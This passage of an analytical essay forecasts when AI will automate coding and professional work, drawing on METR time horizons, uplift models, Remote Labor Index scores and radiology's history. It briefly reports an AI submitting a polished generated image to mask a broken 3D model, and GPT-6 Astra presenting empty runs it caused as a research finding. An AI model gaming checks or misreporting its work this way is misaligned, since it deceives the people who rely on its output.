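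This mostly changes the estimates for models from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly coincide with METR's, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their findings are a bigger problem for projections, because the tasks they analysed go up to only about 30 hours and difficulty may not keep rising steadily after that. If difficulty barely rises between 30 and 300 hours, AI could go from day-long tasks to month-long ones almost at once, but if it rises steeply, that could take years.

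METR's November update added tasks much longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America. But timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive. Even in the January set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. The 2,000-hour rows in the table are therefore much more speculative than the 167-hour rows.

#### The gap between benchmarks and work inside companies

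The writer Ramez Naam makes a more basic objection, that benchmark horizons are far too long to describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success on benchmarks with those from OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that the gap was widening.

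Naam's most dramatic figure is less convincing. He estimates that the best AI had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours in September, 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure, so OpenAI's figure must be about 12 minutes. But this is his own reconstruction, and METR's similar figure of 27 hours is for 50% success. If METR's 80% horizon is about five hours, it is 25 times OpenAI's figure.

Naam acknowledges that some in-house tasks may be impossible, and this could explain part of the gap. If 15% of the tasks that researchers delegate can't be done by anyone, perhaps because the data don't exist, an AI would have to complete 94% of the possible tasks to complete 80% of all tasks. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, this shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of 5.5, but the 50% horizon by only about 1.5. A 33-fold gap would still shrink only to 6-fold. In-house tasks also tend to have vaguer instructions,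 and their human times come from people who already know the project.

OpenAI's published success rates offer a check on whether progress is slower in real work. They cover tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours, in March and October. Fitting METR's kind of curve to each month's two rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve is fitted to just two points, and 16 minutes is far shorter than the tasks measured, but it is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's figures.

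If this is right, OpenAI's agents are learning to complete longer tasks almost as fast as METR's trend predicts, without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Naam would then be right that benchmark trends are a poor guide to when a company can leave AI unsupervised. The dates in the table's 80% rows would be too early for work inside companies, perhaps by years. The 50% rows would need a lower starting point but only a slightly slower rate.

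The faster rate may also be specific to work that computers can check. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics. This evidence is enough for a forecast about writing code, but gives less support to one about deciding what to build. METR's own tests also found that models were still weaker at judgement.

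### Extrapolating uplift

The AI Futures Project now prefers to forecast coding automation from uplift. Lifland and colleagues start from the fact that useless AI gives an uplift of 1x, so the part that AI contributes is the uplift minus one. They assume that this quantity grows exponentially. If uplift is $U_0$ today, Automated Coder requires $U_{AC}$, and uplift minus one doubles every $D$ months, the wait is

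$$T = D \log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}.$$

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the projected date is May 2028.

His 2x lies between METR's trial results and the much higher figures from Anthropic's staff surveys. The doubling time comes mainly from the surveys, in which uplift minus one grew twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the model that staff were using at the end, Mythos Preview, was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The project's more detailed model gives 32x, which the project lowered to 20x because that model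 ignores the fact that AI can also do coding tasks less efficiently than people do.

The formula makes it easy to see which inputs matter most:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift required | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2029 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | March 2030 |
| 4x | 3.6 months | 20x | June 2027 |

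The low figure from METR's trials and the figures from the staff surveys lead to dates about two years apart. Raising the requirement from 20x to 32x adds only four months, so not knowing the exact requirement matters little. The doubling time matters more, and the evidence for it is poor. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The growth in the survey figures is informative only if staff exaggerated equally throughout, and they may have exaggerated more as excitement about their company's tools grew.

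The formula also connects to the 90% test. As with the accounting clerk, if AI takes over a share $s$ of the coding hours and its work needs no checking, uplift is $1/(1-s)$, so uplift minus one is $s/(1-s)$. An uplift of 2x corresponds to AI doing half of the hours, 10x to 90% and 20x to 95%. If uplift minus one grows exponentially, AI's share follows an S-shaped curve, rising fastest around the halfway point and then levelling off. With Kokotajlo's inputs, AI would reach 90% of coding hours in December 2027.

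That is still not 90% of an engineer's job, since specifying and reviewing software also take time. Having to check AI's work would delay the date further. If checking takes a fifth of the time saved, uplift cannot exceed 5x, even when AI does all the coding. The extrapolation to 20x therefore assumes that AI becomes trustworthy enough for engineers to spend almost no time checking its work.

In August, the authors combined the uplift method with two others, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates for Automated Coder, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But all three feed into the same detailed model, so a mistake in that model would affect every date. The authors' final forecasts, which assume that companies go as fast as they can, differed more:

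| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The two forecasts differ mainly in their late dates. The medians are only about two years apart, but Lifland's 90% date is 40 years after Kokotajlo's. Lifland thus considers it much more likely that the trends stop short of automation.

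### What METR found at Anthropic

Three months later, METR's study of Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

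METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably helped start it in late 2025. METR's estimate was lower when it included other developers' models. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

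Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and said it removed so much of the key evidence to avoid helping other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause.

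The public evidence alone supports a weaker conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos brought a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. METR saw the redacted evidence, so its judgement deserves considerable weight, but readers have to take it on trust.

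#### Why faster progress implies much faster researchers

Doubling the speed of AI progress is much harder than doubling the speed of each researcher. AI improves partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and AI helps only with the methods, they have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power are equally important to this work, so tripling its output with the same computing power would require nine times as much labour.

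If overall progress is $a$ times as fast as before, these assumptions give a labour uplift of

$$U = (2a-1)^2.$$

Cotra's own range is about 4x to 9x. She raises it to perhaps 10x because researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x.

The result depends heavily on METR's estimate. If progress is 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, the formula gives an uplift of only 2.6x, close to what other evidence supports for heavy users of coding agents. If progress is three times as fast, it gives 25x. These figures cover all research labour, not only coding, so using them in the uplift model gives only rough dates. With a five-month doubling time from November 2026, an uplift of 2.6x puts Automated Coder in May 2028, the same date as in August. The 10x uplift from METR's central estimate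 puts it in April 2027, about a year earlier.

### The AI Futures Project's November forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This matches METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 if only 80% of the speedup above 1 is counted (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

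Their new forecast is for a Superhuman AI Researcher. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They all now expect it in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance before 2029, and the others expected it later. AI research involves a lot of coding, so these forecasts imply that Automated Coder will probably arrive by the end of 2027 too.

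The authors used several methods, which gave these dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Detailed model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7x | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
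| Extending staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |

Most of these dates fall close together, but the methods aren't independent. They rely heavily on data from Anthropic, and the earliest date depends on the 1.7x figure being correct. When Lifland and colleagues also required their simulations to match an estimated 1.2x in May, the dates became later, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x is slower than the simulations usually predict. They published the update quickly and say it may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

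A reasonable median for Automated Coder is around the end of 2027, a compromise between the May 2028 date that the public evidence gives and the spring 2027 date that follows from METR's central estimate. The range should extend at least to 2030, because the doubling time could lengthen and METR's study covers only one company. AI would take longer to pass the 90% test for an engineer's whole job, particularly at firms where it has to work without clear instructions.

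The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They argue that automated AI researchers would speed up AI research so much that AI would soon surpass the best human experts at virtually everything. They don't base the estimate on measurements of how fast AI is improving at law, accounting or translation. Someone could therefore accept their date for coding but expect other professions to take much longer, if they think faster research would mostly improve AI at tasks computers can check.

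## Estimating the date for long-tail professional skills

METR has measured how well AI models released since 2019 do on software tasks. Nobody has a similar record for skills like drafting an unusual contract or settling a dispute with a longtime customer, and the best measurements of such work go back only about a year. Estimates of when AI will have these long-tail skills therefore rely more on argument than estimates for coding do. Much of the argument is about whether AI has to learn rare skills one by one or improves at all of them together.

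### Why rare skills might come later

Rare skills leave few examples to train on. Developers can pay experts to write more, but they have little reason to if the skill earns little money. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares about 1.7 million American software jobs, at a median pay of $133,000, to about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Software jobs pay about nine times as much in total. A skill that a few hundred people use twice a year is worth far less than either occupation.

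Benchmarks may also favor lucrative work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a test of 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best AI to matter most, such as chip design, finance and law. They deliberately left out industries like government and real estate, and they argue that many tasks already can't justify the price of a top model. If developers use such tests to decide what to improve, AI's skill at less lucrative work will depend on how much improvement carries over from the fields tested.

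Besides a shortage of examples, the difficulty of the work probably holds AI back. Fortune (2026) reported MIT data in which AI succeeded less often on skilled legal and IT work than on the text-based parts of construction and maintenance jobs, even though law and IT are among the best-documented fields.

Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score attempts, and AI is a poor judge of specialist work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built an automated judge for freelance projects and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on older models matched that of human judges. On newer models it was far too generous. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a new bathroom, made with an image generator, along with a malformed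 3D model. A judge could discover the flaw in the 3D model only by opening the file in the right software. Training an AI with a judge that didn't open the file would partly teach it to fake pictures.

Models also lack some knowledge because nobody wrote it down. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write one of his newsletter articles. He gave it the data and earlier posts as style examples, then two rounds of feedback with about forty comments. The result was still stilted and inaccurate, and he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. He thought Claude's data analysis and its lack of context about his preferences held it back more than its prose did.

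Finally, a job may involve many rare skills, and AI might learn some of them much later than others. Suppose there are 20, and AI has a 90% chance of learning each by 2030, independently of the rest. The chance that it learns them all is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

AI can pass the 90% test without learning all 20 rare skills, which shortens the delay. If rare skills take up a fifth of the job's hours, divided evenly among them, and AI does everything else, it passes after learning half of them. The number of separate skills would delay AI from doing 99% of the job much more than from doing 90%. The number also matters more in jobs that consist mainly of unusual cases. If rare skills take up 60% of the hours, AI needs five-sixths of them to pass.

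### Why the tail might fall at once

The same general model does all this work, and a new version usually improves on the old one in many fields. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is just a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check. He believes the usual training methods still work there but take longer, and that models carry over skill from work that is easier to check.

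AI can be very bad at a skill today and still be only two or three years behind its progress in coding, if it improves at the same rate in both. Epoch AI reports that time horizons for visual computer use, where AI has to look at a screen and click, were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures but growing about as fast. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. With two doublings a year, AI would reach a given task length about three years later than in coding. At METR's latest rate, one doubling every 3.6 months, the delay would be 19 to 24 months.

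Some measurements of judgement support Todd's view. Redwood Research had experts score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and compared AI's scores with theirs. If the trend since 2023 continues, AI would match the experts in the first half of 2028. Todd also cites a benchmark of realistic legal tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company. GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of the tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. The two scores appear to come from different versions of the benchmark, so the pace is uncertain, but at two percentage points a month AI would reach 90% at the end of 2029.

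AI has already overtaken experts at one kind of judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI chooses which experiments to run, a skill researchers call taste. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 experts. This is only modest evidence about the accounting clerk's kind of judgement, because each experiment produced a number showing how well it had worked, and she gets no such number after giving a late payer another sixty days.

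Todd also points to sales. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, and books that are more than a quarter AI-written bring in about 10% of book revenue. This shows people will pay for AI's work even in fields where its quality can't be checked quickly. It is weaker evidence that the work matches a professional's, because buyers also care about price.

### What AI can do with a freelancer's brief

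The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, is the broadest test of whether AI can complete professional projects. It has 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder. They come from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and the average was 28.9 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

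An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human judges compare this with what a paid professional delivered. The index's score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. In the tests published in July 2026, each agent had up to 24 hours and could use more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it.

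In October 2025, the best agent passed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had passed 38 (15.8%). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Even in July, some of the failures were close to professional work. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety judged that a client wouldn't accept it as finished.

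The index also shows why time horizons are poor for forecasting long-tail skills. In coding, AI succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. On the index's projects, its success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the professional's working time increased. AI couldn't do some work that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but it took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. A forecaster therefore can't infer much about whether AI can handle a two-hour job in another field from its ability to handle 27-hour software tasks.

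Low success rates also raise the cost of each success. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project in the July tests. If every attempt had used the full budget, each success would have cost about $950, more than the average project was worth. At a 41.3% success rate and the same budget, each success would cost about $360, and the client would still have to work out which two in five projects were good enough.

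The projects test rare technical skills, but each comes with a written brief and the necessary files, so a freelancer who has never met the client can do it. They therefore provide little evidence about skills that depend on knowing a particular firm, such as the clerk's knowledge of a discount the founder agreed to over the phone.

### Projecting the index to 90%

The simplest projection is a straight line through the scores for October 2025 and November 2026. The score rose by 38.8 points in those 13 months, or about 3 points a month. At that rate, it would reach 90% after another 16 months, in March 2028.

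A straight line would eventually pass 100%, so a logistic curve is more natural. This S-shaped curve assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success rises at a steady rate. That logarithm was −3.66 at a score of 2.5% and −0.35 at 41.3%, an increase of 0.255 a month. At 90% it is 2.20, so the remaining wait in months is

$$\frac{2.20 - (-0.35)}{0.255} \approx 10.$$

This puts the date in September 2027. Both methods overestimate the July 2026 score, which was 15.8%. The straight line gives 29% for that month and the logistic curve gives 20%. AI therefore improved more slowly before July than either method implies, and faster afterwards. The table shows how the date changes with the scores used.

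| Scores used | Straight line to 90% | Logistic curve to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026 | 16 months (March 2028) | 10 months (September 2027) |
| 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November 2026 | 8 months (July 2027) | 8 months (July 2027) |
| 2.5% in October 2025 and 21% in November 2026 | 48 months (November 2030) | 20 months (July 2028) |

The last row replaces Fable 5.2's score with that of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its dates are much later, so the projection depends heavily on Fable 5.2's score. Random error in the first score matters less. If AI had passed three or nine projects in October 2025 instead of six, the logistic date in the first row would move by less than two months.

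Some of the growth came from better testing conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave the July models stronger software and found that the critic agent improved their work. Developers can keep improving such tools, but a forecaster shouldn't assume equally large gains every few months.

The remaining projects may also be harder than the ones AI already passes. A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter pointed out that 35.7% of AI's early failures on the index were incomplete or malformed and 45.6% fell below professional standards. An agent can fairly easily stop submitting incomplete work by checking its files. Learning to draw a ring as well as a jeweller does may take much longer. If most of the remaining projects require that kind of skill, the score will level off sooner than the logistic curve does.

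Both methods also assume that AI can eventually pass every project. If some briefs are ambiguous or the judges disagree about taste, even an excellent designer might pass only 95% of them. Fitting the logistic curve with that ceiling delays the date by about two months, to November 2027. With a ceiling of 88%, AI would never reach 90%.

Passing the 90% test may not require scoring 90% on the index, because AI could match most professionals and still score far below that. Suppose a second professional did all 240 projects exactly as well as the first, and the judges called a third of the comparisons ties. She would win a third and lose a third, so she would score 67%, counting ties as successes. If the judges pass anything a reasonable client would accept, she would score much higher. Having other professionals redo a sample of the projects would show which of these scores is closer to what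 a human would get.

The projects also aren't a random sample of professional work. They include a lot of design and media work but no medicine, teaching or court work, so the projected dates apply at best to freelance projects with clear briefs.

### Why results inside organisations look worse

The choice of tasks can reverse the conclusion about whether AI can do professional work. OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on realistic tasks from 44 occupations. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it, and Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. But Opus 4.6 passed only 4.2% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Someone relying on GDPval would have concluded in early 2026 that AI had reached professional level in most fields.

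Epoch AI argues that researchers build benchmarks from clean tasks with a clear end because they want to run the tests often and cheaply. Kan and colleagues criticize GDPval for selecting fields by their share of the economy instead of by where AI matters most. That makes GDPval less useful for tracking the best models, but its broad choice of fields helps with forecasting rare skills.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on messier work in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave it tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. For each task, they listed what they would require of an employee and counted how many of these requirements the AI met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task.

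One failure shows why a person still had to check everything. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty runs as an important finding about the models it was testing. A good employee might also set the limit too low, but would look into why so many answers were missing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

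AI can average 82% and still pass no tasks because one serious fault is enough to fail a task, as with the ten-step tasks earlier. If a task had ten independent requirements and AI met each one 82% of the time, it would pass 14% of attempts. At 93%, it would pass about half. A fairly small improvement could therefore take AI from failing most tasks to passing many of them. But Hong and colleagues warn that the requirements AI already meets may be the easy ones, in which case the last few points will take longer.

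The lack of passes also partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI learns to do, the test could show no passes for years while AI takes over more of the staff's work. Keeping those tasks and weighting each by the hours it takes would be better for forecasting the 90% test.

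METR's tests from November also include tasks that depend on judgement. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the AI capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", and they found improvement on the hard-to-score tasks too. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, emphasises how far AI still has to go. It reports that the models failed to design a useful evaluation and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

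Those accounts are compatible, since models can improve rapidly at scoring arguments while remaining worse at it than people. But a count of useful designs stays at zero until a model produces the first one, even if models are improving. A better measure for forecasting would be how much work METR's staff must do to make each design usable.

### Judgement and context as the limit

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who developed the *AI as Normal Technology* framework with Narayanan, wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. He and Narayanan expect judgement and context to determine how fast work is automated. Narayanan suggests in his keynote for *AI as Normal Technology* that deciding what software to build and taking responsibility for the result may take more work as AI speeds up the coding. He expects many professionals to become like crane operators, who leave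 the heavy lifting to a machine but stay in control of it.

His team's research on reliability gives this view some support. The team measured whether agents get the same result each time, cope with small changes, recognise their own failures and avoid irreversible damage. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If AI needed another 20 points before a firm could let it do specialist work unsupervised, getting there at that pace would take four to eight years.

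Narayanan also argues that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working unsupervised, and handling work where mistakes have serious consequences. This is a particular problem for rare skills. A company can build a dedicated product for reading invoices, test it thoroughly and let it run unsupervised. Few companies will do that for supplier bankruptcies, so a general-purpose agent has to handle them, and a mistake may cost the firm its deposit.

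This is a good reason to expect rare skills to lag, but it doesn't show that the lag will last decades. Narayanan himself hopes that reliability will keep improving. Firms can also supply some of the missing context by writing more of it down, as Amodei suggests. Where a client insists that a named person be responsible for the work, as with certified translation, the obstacle is liability rather than quality.

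### Judging the five-to-ten-year estimate

Five to ten years from the end of 2026 is the end of 2031 to the end of 2036. Most projections from benchmarks give earlier dates. The Remote Labor Index points to 2027 or 2028 if Fable 5.2's score is the right guide, and the legal benchmark points to about 2029. Todd expects AI to be superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks after four more years of current trends.

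He adds that it could happen much faster if AI discovers more efficient ways of learning. Researchers can check quickly whether a new learning method works, so finding one may be the kind of problem AI is already good at. A model that learned from a few examples, as a new employee does, would greatly reduce the shortage of training data for every rare skill at once. It could also learn a firm's habits by working there. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, an estimate that relies on a similar speed-up in research.

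The date could be later because AI has improved most on work that someone has already described in full. For example, OpenAI's in-house success rates imply that the length of tasks its agents complete 80% of the time hardly grew between March and October 2026. If that continues, AI will take on increasingly long projects but still need a person to check each one, and the cost of checking could keep it from passing the 90% test for many years.

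People also tend to overlook parts of their own jobs until AI does the rest. Epoch AI gives its podcast as an example. Staff used to think of preparation as writing good questions, but if AI wrote the questions, they would still have to understand the answers and ask good follow-ups during the recording. A forecaster who describes a job as a short list of tasks will leave out such work and predict a date that is too early.

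Ho allows for this in the forecast for his own job. In February he gave AI an even chance of rebuilding a complex interactive website by late 2027, of publishing an article across two websites by mid-2028, and of writing one to his liking by late 2028 or early 2029. He expected to move on to other work as AI took over these tasks, and to lose his job to AI only after a handful more years. That suggests he would lose it in the early 2030s, at the early end of the common estimate.

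A reasonable median date for AI to pass the 90% test in most computer-based professions is around 2030, two to three years after a median of late 2027 for automated coding. This is later than the date implied by the index because much professional work lacks a complete brief, and earlier than Ho's date because the test leaves out the last tenth of the job. The range should be wide, perhaps with a one-in-five chance before 2029 and a one-in-five chance after 2036, because nobody has measured how quickly AI is learning the unwritten parts of a job.

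"Five to ten years" is therefore somewhat late as a median estimate, but it is a sensible range for the date by which a forecaster can be fairly confident that AI will have these skills. The estimate also combines skills that AI will probably acquire at different times. AI may match most professionals at rare technical work with a clear brief, such as modelling a ring, by 2028 or 2029. Skills that depend on one firm's history could take until the early 2030s or later. Disputes and bankruptcies take up only 5% of the accounting clerk's hours, so AI could pass the test for her job years before it handles them as well as she does.

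## From what AI can do to what it replaces

The median dates of late 2027 for automated coding and around 2030 for most computer-based professions are forecasts of when AI will be able to do the work. To predict when AI will actually do most of it, a forecaster has to add the adoption lag. To predict the effect on jobs, they also have to estimate how much more work customers will buy once it gets cheaper. Radiology is a useful check on both steps because a famous 2016 forecast gave AI at most ten years, which have now passed.

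### Why adoption takes time

An AI system can't do the accounting clerk's job until someone connects it to the wholesaler's bank, accounting software and email, and writes down what the founder agreed over the phone. Much of this setup work costs a small firm as much as a large one, which may be why small firms use AI less. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. More than two-thirds of firms with up to three employees never used generative AI, compared with 39% of firms with more than eleven.

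Once an AI system is running, checking its output can use up the time it saves. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which detections are false. Wu writes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026) that you can't safely delegate a task unless you understand it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes. A firm may therefore have to keep training people in work that AI mostly does.

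Liability and licensing can stop a firm from using AI without a human professional, however good the AI is. German law reserves some company tax filings for licensed advisers, and some American malpractice insurers don't cover diagnoses that software makes without a doctor. A new law or insurance policy can suddenly remove such an obstacle. Sellers can also take on the risk. The maker of IDx-DR, which screens patients for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, compensates clinics for the software's errors if they have followed the instructions.

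The savings also have to cover the cost of installing the system. In the clerk's invented year, AI could take over 1,120 hours of work. If checking takes a fifth of that time, the wholesaler saves 896 hours, worth about $27,000 at $30 an hour. A $50,000 installation would then pay for itself in just under two years, leaving aside running costs. If checking takes three-fifths of the time, the savings fall to about $13,000 a year and the installation would take almost four years to pay for itself. In that second case, if the wholesaler expects installation to cost half as much next year, waiting would lose it $13,000 in savings but cut the installation cost by $25,000, so the owner might reasonably wait.

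Reorganising the work usually takes longest. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that traditional companies often change their organisation very little even when AI makes individual employees more productive. Software companies have a particular problem with training, which the developer Seldo (2026) describes in *We are all Product Engineers now*. Junior programmers used to spend about a decade writing well-specified code that seniors reviewed, and this taught them the judgement that seniors need. Seldo expects agents to take over writing, reviewing, maintaining and deploying code, while people keep deciding what to build and what counts as good. A company that no longer needs juniors to write code has to find another way to train people for those decisions.

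### Radiology, ten years after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than people within five years, or ten at most, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*.

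He was right about some scans almost immediately. CheXNet, an AI model from 2017, detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models, as Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Today's tools also measure tumours, move urgent scans up the queue and draft preliminary interpretations.

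But most of the models Mousa describes do one task on one type of image, such as detecting lung nodules on a chest CT scan. About 60% of them are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. To cover a day's work, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models. The economist Gans points out that somebody still has to choose the right one.

Models also do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks. Their performance can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that didn't supply the training data. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding, because both look bright on the image.

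Mammography had already shown that early trials can mislead. The FDA approved software for finding breast cancer in 1998, after trials in which it helped doctors read mammograms more accurately. From 2001 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid doctors $7 extra per scan for using it, and by 2010 about 74% of the country's mammograms were read with such software. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that clinics using the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. Doctors may have trusted the software too much. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts found about half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without the prompts found 68%.

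The number of radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in the decade after Hinton's remark, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives their average pay in 2025 as $571,000, up 9% in a year. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025. In May 2026 one recruitment site counted 7,469 open radiology jobs, a fifth of them open for more than 60 days.

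In 2025 Hinton said he had been talking only about image analysis. That narrower forecast was partly right. AI had outperformed radiologists at detecting particular findings but, as of Mousa's account, not at reading the full range of scans in ordinary hospitals. The forecast was plainly wrong as career advice, because a doctor who started training in 2016 would have qualified in the early 2020s, when there was a shortage of radiologists.

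#### Which explanations hold up

The best-supported explanation is that hospitals never had the option of replacing radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The FDA also holds software that works without a doctor to a much higher standard, which includes reliably rejecting any image it can't handle. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examined ten randomly chosen AI radiology products. Only one had its own billing code, and doctors could bill for it only in combination with human work.

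These rules are partly a response to the technology's weaknesses, though. A commenter on the post suggested that regulators may have kept AI from working alone because it wasn't good enough. We can't tell from this history how many hospitals would have replaced radiologists if the law had let them.

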